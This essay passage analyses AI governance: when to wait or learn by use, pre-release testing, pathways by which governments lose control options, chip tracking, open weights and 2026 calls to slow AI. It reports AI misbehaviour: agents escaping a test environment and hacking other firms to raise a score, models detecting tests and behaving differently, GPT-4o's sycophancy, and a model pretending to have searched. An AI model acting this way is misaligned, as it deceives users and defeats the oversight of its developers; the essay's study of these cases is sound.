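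Gans accepts that much of AI's effect may be hard to reverse. In a later essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he recommends small experiments and reforms that make adoption easier to undo. His paper gives the example of a digital library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter. If AI later makes it easy to forge old photographs and documents, people could check a doubtful one against the library. Somebody has to build the library before convincing forgeries are everywhere, so even Gans, the economist best known for opposing delay, has identified a measure that must be taken early.

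### How much use does it take?

Environmental economists had the same argument forty years ago. Arrow and Fisher's case for postponing development assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. In 1984, A. Myrick Freeman and, separately, Miller and Lad pointed out that the conclusion changes if the information comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann (1987), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, conceded the point and called the first situation independent learning and the second dependent learning. Learning is independent in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and dependent in Gans's.

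Fisher and Hanemann thought the practical importance of dependent learning depended on whether development is the only source of the information and how much development it takes. Their example was oil off the Californian coast. Nobody can be sure how much is there without drilling, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. They thought such cases were atypical, because the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy, such as the medicinal value of wild species.

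The answer to the second question can matter more than the choice between adopting and waiting. Suppose a trial covering a share s of all possible uses would settle whether the technology is harmful, and nobody can undo those uses. In the two-period example, the trial is worth 8 − 4s.

| What reveals the harm by the second period | Wait | Adopt everything now | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study, without any use | 8 | 4 | No trial needed |
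| Any use at all | 2 | 4 | Just under 8, for a tiny trial |
| Use of half | 2 | 4 | 6, for a trial of half |
| Use, with a chance that rises in step with it | 2 | 4 | 4.7, for a trial of two-thirds |

A tiny trial that settles the question is therefore almost as good as a free study. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) traces this result to Fisher and Hanemann, who found that if any development reveals the truth, it is best to develop either the smallest possible amount or everything at once. Attanasi and Montesano consider it more realistic that larger trials reveal more, as when a forester has to fell many trees before the effect on a rare species becomes clear. In their model, the prospect of learning from a trial can lead a decision-maker to preserve more of the forest, because it makes partial development worthwhile.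 They also find that a trial becomes more valuable as outside research becomes more likely to succeed, so spending on either the trial or the research is not a reason to neglect the other.

Businesses face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying immediately, waiting, and running a limited pilot, which costs something but teaches the firm how to use the technology before it commits. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning from both the passage of time and use of the technology, which leads to a cap on how fast the technology may grow.

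Small trials are attractive in these models because harm is proportional to use. A chatbot that misleads one user in a thousand will do a hundredth of the damage if a hundredth as many people use it. This doesn't hold for anything that can spread by itself. Releasing one fertile pair of modified fish into a lake could eventually do as much damage as releasing a thousand pairs.

### What testers have found before release

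Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers of AI before anyone suffers an attack. While testing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic found that the model could identify and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old, in an operating system known mainly for its security, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026).

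Anthropic then held back general release and gave the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes. This was a trial like the few exploratory wells Fisher and Hanemann had in mind. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find in a previous version. The laboratory tests showed what the model could do and the trial showed how useful it was to defenders, but neither could show how much damage criminals would do with a model like it.

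Testers are worse at catching bad habits that show up in ordinary conversation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had looked good in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The problem became clear after two days of wide use, and on Monday 28 April the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

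This case seems to fit Gans's argument well, in that the harm appeared only in use, it appeared fast, and the company could withdraw the update. But wider use wasn't the only way to find the problem. Some of OpenAI's own testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and the company overruled them because users in the trial liked it. It had no test for sycophancy before release. The trial probably missed the problem because of what it measured, since people tend to enjoy flattery, rather than because it was small. People often learn from use what to test for, and OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, so the next model with this fault may never reach the public.

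In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations between users and an older model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted how often the new replies went wrong and compared that rate with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

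When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On the types of misbehaviour where the researchers could compare the replays with a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92 percent of the time and the prompts 54 percent. The replays would also have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

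The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. The researchers predicted that the calculator fault would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but it occurred 35.2 times, about 21 times as often. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which better engineering might remove.

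Rare disasters are harder to catch. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a one in ten chance of including such a failure. Replayed conversations also can't show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of the real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. This matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. An international panel found that some models can now tell the difference and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes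 and Emerging Risks*. The panel also concluded that tests before release do not always predict what happens afterwards, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

So the two kinds of learning are less distinct than they are in either model. Williams and colleagues could test an unreleased model well only because millions of people had already used its predecessors. Their method was still informative, but less accurate, when they used older public conversations instead of recent private ones.

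### Harms that no laboratory contains

Other harms arise from how a whole society responds to AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. A company can test whether its model writes a convincing false news story, but it can't test whether such stories will make voters stop believing true ones.

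Schools are an especially difficult case, and both sides use them as an example. Gans points out that a short experiment might find that AI makes pupils less motivated but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that emerge over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman give language models in secondary schools as an example of irreversible adoption, since they may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning. Both could easily be right. If so, we learn little by waiting, and full adoption is hard to undo. The best course is then a trial in some schools that runs long enough to show the effects, with other schools for comparison. That takes years, and pupils can use AI at home in the meantime, which makes the comparison less reliable.

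For a few harms, neither kind of learning may help much. Gans sets aside the worry that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because he doubts that any learning process could guide policy on it. A society that learned of this harm by experiencing it might no longer be able to act on what it had learned.

Gans's argument is also weaker against a pause in development than against a pause in use. He wrote partly in response to an open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He describes this as a pause on adoption, but existing models would have stayed in use. People would have kept discovering how those models affected schools and jobs, and researchers could have kept studying them. The pause would have delayed knowledge of harms that only stronger models cause. That delay matters more if lessons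 from one generation of models apply poorly to the next, and the forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest that they apply imperfectly even between closely related models.

### When a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it

Neither model covers human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to include "nonexistential misuses". Their 20 percent therefore comes partly from a question about extinction, but the damage in their model is at most five times a sector's output. Gans mainly discusses jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity. In both models, people survive the disaster and can measure the damage and switch the technology off where possible.

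Changing that assumption removes the benefit of learning by doing. Suppose a harmful technology destroys everything the first time anyone uses it, and the loss is L in either period. In the two-period example, adopting now is worth 16 − 0.2L. If no study is possible, waiting is worth 8 − 0.2L, which is always worse than adopting now because the government runs the same risk later and enjoys the benefits for half as long. The choice is then between adopting now and never adopting, and never adopting is better if L is more than 80. If a study can show whether the technology is harmful without anyone using it, waiting is worth 8 and is better than adopting now if L is more than 40.

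Even when the danger is extinction, a pause is pointless if nothing can be learned from it. A government has a reason to wait if it expects to find out how dangerous the technology is. If it fears the worst and doesn't expect to find out, it has a reason to ban the technology instead. The evidence would have to come from something other than a fatal accident, such as theory, experiments on weaker systems or failures small enough to survive. Experiments on weaker systems are the most accessible of these, but they are informative only if stronger systems go wrong in similar ways.

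*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) does model catastrophe, with a regulator that must commit to a rule before knowing how safety research works. The paper considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is and how much of the knowledge transfers to stronger models, among other things. In some of them, computing power spent on safety also makes AI more capable. The regulator chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case mistake, measured by how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than if it had known the truth. This is the regret rule from the dying lake example, applied to ignorance about safety research.

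## Which options for controlling AI are closing?

Research into AI's dangers is useful to governments only if they can still act on the results. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks which developments would take that ability away. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. His paper addresses the narrower question of whether major governments could still impose effective restrictions if they later decided that the risks had become unacceptable.

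He has in mind the regime proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett et al., 2025). States would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Other countries would verify each state's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

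The regime targets training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a model exists, nobody can prove that they have deleted it, because training normally leaves copies on many machines and even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His term includes models that could substantially help to develop a more harmful one. AI companies already use models to speed up their research, so people could disagree about whether a model that fits his definition exists yet.

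### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse. The grades are his own judgements.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Somebody defeats the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training | Developers train models across scattered sites; limits on research fail | |
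| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one; releases one; releases one that can run and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between states changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

The five pathways in the "almost impossible" column all involve information, either a method or a copy of a model. As noted earlier, a government can't make chemists forget a process, even if it closes the factory that uses it. The political pathways are easier to reverse, because leaders and public opinion change.

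A reversible failure can still have an irreversible result. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to somebody developing a dangerous model. Two of the eight, defeated monitoring and refused inspections, can themselves be reversed. A state that refuses inspectors for two years can later let them in, but it can't prove that it has deleted any models it trained in the meantime.

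### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A training compute threshold works only if a dangerous model needs a lot of computation, and better algorithms and training data keep reducing the amount. Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of k each year. If a model needs N chips today, then M chips will be enough after

ln(N/M) / ln(k)

years. Barnett cites estimates of k that range from 3 to 60. The table applies them to a model that needs 100,000 chips today, assuming that training always takes the same time on the same kind of chip.

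| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Years until 100 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

If governments leave clusters of up to 100 chips unmonitored, they will lose control of this model after between 20 months and six years. Monitoring smaller clusters would gain them some time, but they would have to watch many more people. Barnett thinks this kind of control would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough for training. Better hardware shortens the time further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with even the slowest rate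 in the table, that would cut the cost of training the model by a factor of 3.9 a year.

DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as much computation to train as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but it scores 146 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, compared with GPT-4's 126. For scale, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered it and missed the much stronger model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores higher partly because it can work through a problem at length before it answers. That uses computation when people run the model, which a limit on training doesn't count.

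The figure of 60× per year is probably too high for this purpose. It is an average that Scher calculated with his own subjective weights in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The median of the same results was 16×, and he expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, makes a rough guess of 10×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×.

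Scher's figures also describe how little compute developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached, sometimes by learning from the stronger model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If a treaty had stopped anyone from building the larger model, nobody could have copied it. However, some studies that try to exclude such copying still find very fast progress.

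Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, anyone training secretly on a small cluster would benefit less from algorithmic progress than the usual estimates suggest, and a cap on training compute would slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real training runs.

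*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar reason to expect slower erosion. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up their own improvement without more hardware, one of Barnett's main worries. Without such acceleration, a threshold seems likely to stay useful for several years, but not for decades unless governments also restrict research.

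Distributed training could defeat a threshold even if algorithms stopped improving. A developer links many small clusters, each legal on its own, instead of using one large data centre. Barnett cites a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet without having to trust one another. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using their intelligence agencies. He grades this pathway difficult rather than almost impossible to reverse, presumably because each response might work for a while.

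### Are the chips spreading?

AI chips are unusually easy to control because few companies make or own them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Barnett thinks that without deliberate intervention, chips will spread until governments can no longer find enough of them.

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chip production isn't obviously becoming less concentrated either. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

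But as the total number of chips grows, more of them can go untracked even when their share is small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock, but would be enough for six training runs of 100,000 chips each. The median estimate for 2025 alone was 480,000, three times the figure for 2024. Nobody knows how many of these chips are kept together in one place. Some sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, while the largest alleged schemes involved tens of thousands.

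American export controls caused some of this smuggling, and Epoch AI thinks tighter rules caused part of the 2025 increase by making smuggling more profitable. Barnett recommends stricter enforcement to keep chips where governments can find them, but a partly enforced ban can turn recorded sales into hidden ones. Hidden sales do leave traces in trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

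The chance to track new chips still looks wide open, but the chance to find existing ones is probably shrinking. Tracking new chips could also stop being an option if more countries learned to make advanced ones, though Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, ban some of them, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run a copy privately. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again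 a few times.

Each release is irreversible only for the model released. A government that failed to restrict one model can still restrict the next, so the window closes separately for each level of capability. How long each window lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

| Comparison | How far open models lag |
|---|---|
| Overall capability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
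| Overall capability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI, models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Epoch AI figures, from *Open-weight models*, don't show a steady trend, and the AISI figures rest on only two models from 2026. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that the open model GLM-5.2 was still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The lag is short on every measure, though, so a rule that covers only closed models would delay wide access to a capability by months rather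 than years.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. But nobody can now withdraw the ability of GLM-5.3, a later version, to turn security fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI reports that it did this for roughly $1,000 per attack, using fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

Restricting open weights would also sacrifice their benefits. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer and can rely on them not to change. It also uses open models in some of its own safety research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the software company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack. A limit on open weights would therefore need evidence that a particular model's dangers outweigh these benefits.

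### Dependence on AI

Society's dependence on AI makes the technology harder to control for political rather than technical reasons. Barnett expects restraint to become less popular as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI. Investors also have money at stake. Spending on AI data centres and equipment was 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to *Isabel Juniewicz*, an Epoch AI page that collects one researcher's work.

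Similarly, the car's users and makers came to have an interest in keeping it as it was. But a limit on training wouldn't switch off the AI that people already use. Hospitals could keep their current models, and the main losers would be those who had invested in better ones. Barnett accepts that job losses or misuse could also turn the public against AI. Social media became harder to restrict as it spread, but after two decades Australia found the political support to restrict it.

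### Keeping an option without using it

Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report on AI capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. He says none of these measures amounts to a halt. In remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI made the same distinction to Canadian members of parliament: "Building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development."

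People who don't want a halt can support such measures. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Anthropic supported having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), though, treats the option partly as a first step. It calls for a halt that might last decades, but asks only to preserve the option because too few people yet support using it. Opponents of a halt may reasonably worry that these measures could lead to one, but that doesn't make a register of chips less useful.

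Barnett's recommendations differ in how much they restrict people now. Reporting what a model can do doesn't stop anyone from building it, and neither does research on monitoring. But he also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Export controls on chipmaking equipment stop some countries from building a chip industry. Both measures restrict trade from the day they begin, even if governments never limit AI development.

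Barnett's recommendations barely touch the five pathways he considers almost impossible to reverse. Chip tracking doesn't stop researchers from publishing better algorithms. A reporting rule might warn a government that a company was about to train or release a dangerous model, but the government would still need the power to stop it. Barnett writes that a regime that permits such a model's development or release "may fail to preserve the option of future restraint". Taken strictly, this means that keeping the option open requires a limit on development, at least for the most capable models. Measures such as chip tracking and reporting rules can preserve a government's ability to enforce a limit, but not the conditions that would make the limit effective.

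### Acting before a threshold nobody can see

Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which AI system would be the first that nobody could contain. We might learn only afterwards that we had passed a point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

This reasoning could justify acting at any date, because nobody could identify the point of no return in 2016 either, and perhaps nobody will be able to in 2040. We may also have passed it already, in which case acting now would be too late. To recommend a date, we need some idea of how likely the option is to disappear if governments wait.

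Suppose a measure costs 1 a year and would certainly preserve an option worth 50. Waiting a year saves 1, so acting now is worthwhile if the chance of losing the option during that year is above 2 percent. Someone who thinks the option will vanish within the next twenty years, with each year equally likely, puts that chance at 5 percent and should act. If the measure were a development limit that cost 20 a year, the chance would have to exceed 40 percent to justify acting now.

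The threshold is equally unknown in both cases, so the decision has to depend on how burdensome the measure is and on a rough belief about how soon the option will disappear. Scher and colleagues use much the same argument to support limits on development. They say that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments should set conservative limits. That may be right, but justifying a limit takes much stronger evidence than justifying a register.

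To make the argument specific, an advocate would have to explain what will remove the option and why nobody could restore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that anyone claiming a permanent loss must explain why realistic ways of reversing it would stay unavailable. Published algorithms and weights meet this standard, but the influence of AI companies doesn't, and Barnett doesn't claim that it does.

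The time a measure takes to work also matters. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify the location of advanced AI chips. It was still not law in early December 2026, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Even if the bill passed in December 2026, the requirement could take effect 31 months after the bill was introduced. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start of that period would need about 260 by the end.

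Such figures can give an approximate deadline. If the largest untracked cluster has 1,000 chips and a dangerous model needs 100,000 today, the cluster will be large enough in two years at the tenfold rate, and in just over four at the threefold rate. A measure that takes 31 months would be in time only at the threefold rate. The 100,000 figure is the weak point, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Better capability tests could narrow this down, which is a good reason to begin with reporting rules.

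### How cheap are these measures?

Barnett describes the costs today as "relatively small", and the Chip Security Act provides a partial test of that claim. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million over about five years, mostly for ten extra staff. It expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only requests for information from firms that don't need an export licence. For legal reasons, the office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates, so the estimate leaves out what exporters would spend on securing their chips. A June 2026 version of the bill, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the government analyse those costs first.

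Feasibility seems to be less of an obstacle than the industry has suggested. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but representatives of Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could implement them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill might still do little to keep the option open. As Rehman points out, the government could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

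In a blog post, Nvidia objects that kill switches and built-in back doors create single points of failure that attackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a similar objection to location tracking and warns that it could harm allies who use American chips. Trade could also suffer if foreign buyers stopped trusting the chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that Chinese authorities had already raised suspicions of back doors in Nvidia's products.

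CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, back doors and spyware, and that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. This is a good defence of the bill but not of Barnett's proposal, which would require chips to confirm their location in order to function. A chip that stops working when it can't confirm its location has something very like a kill switch. Critics described in Export Compliance Daily (2025) worry about privacy and fear that location tracking will lead to more intrusive controls on chips, though for Barnett those further controls are part of the purpose.

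Some of the measures could also concentrate power. If small buyers have to rent from large cloud companies, those companies will know more about their customers and gain more political influence, which Barnett lists among his fifteen pathways. Governments would also gain power. Barnett and Scher admit that somebody could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and they hope that careful design and shared control between countries would reduce the danger. The danger is much smaller with a reporting rule, because knowing what a model can do doesn't let a government switch off its critics' computers.

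## What is the case for limiting AI development now?

A register of chips keeps open the option of limiting AI development later, but doesn't limit it now. Since 2023, several groups have asked companies and governments to limit development or prepare to do so. They all think time is short, but for different reasons. Some fear irreversible harm or believe the chance to act will soon pass. Others mainly want more time for research that would make AI safer.

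### A pause, then a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the first prominent proposal to limit AI development in March 2023. Its open letter, which Gans was partly answering, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could have continued during the pause.

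The signatories mostly wanted more time. They wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. This sets a standard of evidence but no deadline, and it is hard to see why six months would have been enough to meet it.

In October 2025 the institute published a much stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

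The 2025 proposal is based on the risk of irreversible harm. The Future of Life Institute listed human extinction and the loss of human control among its concerns, but the statement sets no deadline and does not argue that a ban would be harder to adopt later. The first condition for lifting the ban resembles waiting for a study, as in the two-period example, since the ban could end once scientists had the answer. The second condition is different because a well-informed public might still refuse to lift the ban.

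Both proposals would restrict development rather than release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, explains why tests before release may come too late. By then the dangerous model exists, and somebody could steal it or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Buyers can also modify a model that passed its tests, and removing its safeguards may cost as little as $200. The article therefore proposes that governments decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. This approach faces Collingridge's information problem, because officials would have to recognise a dangerous system from its design.

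### What changed in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause model training. Sam Altman, its chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast progress, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

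A week later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, in case society needs "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for a pause.

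The signatories think the window for action is closing because AI companies may be close to automating AI research. After that, capabilities could advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Tools for slowing down would have to exist by then, and no company or country wants to slow down alone. The request is modest because, as with Kefauver's stalled drug bill, having a workable measure ready can be useful and does little harm even if nobody ends up needing it.

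Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Heads of other large AI companies soon backed the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Amodei's first reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was the OpenAI incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

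Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei's main argument is that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on making them safe, could greatly reduce the risk.

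In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would bar a model much more capable than its predecessors from helping to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He still rejects a pause in development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful developers can make it safe.

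A 60-day wait slows progress most when progress is fastest. If each generation of models takes a year to build, the wait makes the cycle about 16 percent longer. If AI has cut the cycle to 60 days, the same wait could double it. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

Anthropic has set its own wait at only 14 days. It also postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The gap between 14 and 60 days illustrates the pressure that the July signatories described, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage.

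### How much time would the waits buy?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates the effect of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He assumes that each wait applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
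|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, as proposed for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, as adopted by Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

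Lifland welcomes the waits but thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. Under his plan, if China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei and Lifland both want time for safety research and differ mainly on how much is needed, a question on which nobody has good evidence.

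The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop, because even slowing to 50 would not be enough, and he thinks Amodei's offer is closer to 85. The comparison fits if there is a single point of disaster and nobody learns anything while approaching it. If studying each new model makes the danger easier to see, slowing down has some value, although stopping to look for the danger would still be safer.

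### The claim that time is running out

Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence, relies most openly on the argument that the window for action is closing. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, he urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, meaning an accident alarming enough to change policy but small enough to survive. Waiting is risky because the next accident may be too large to survive.

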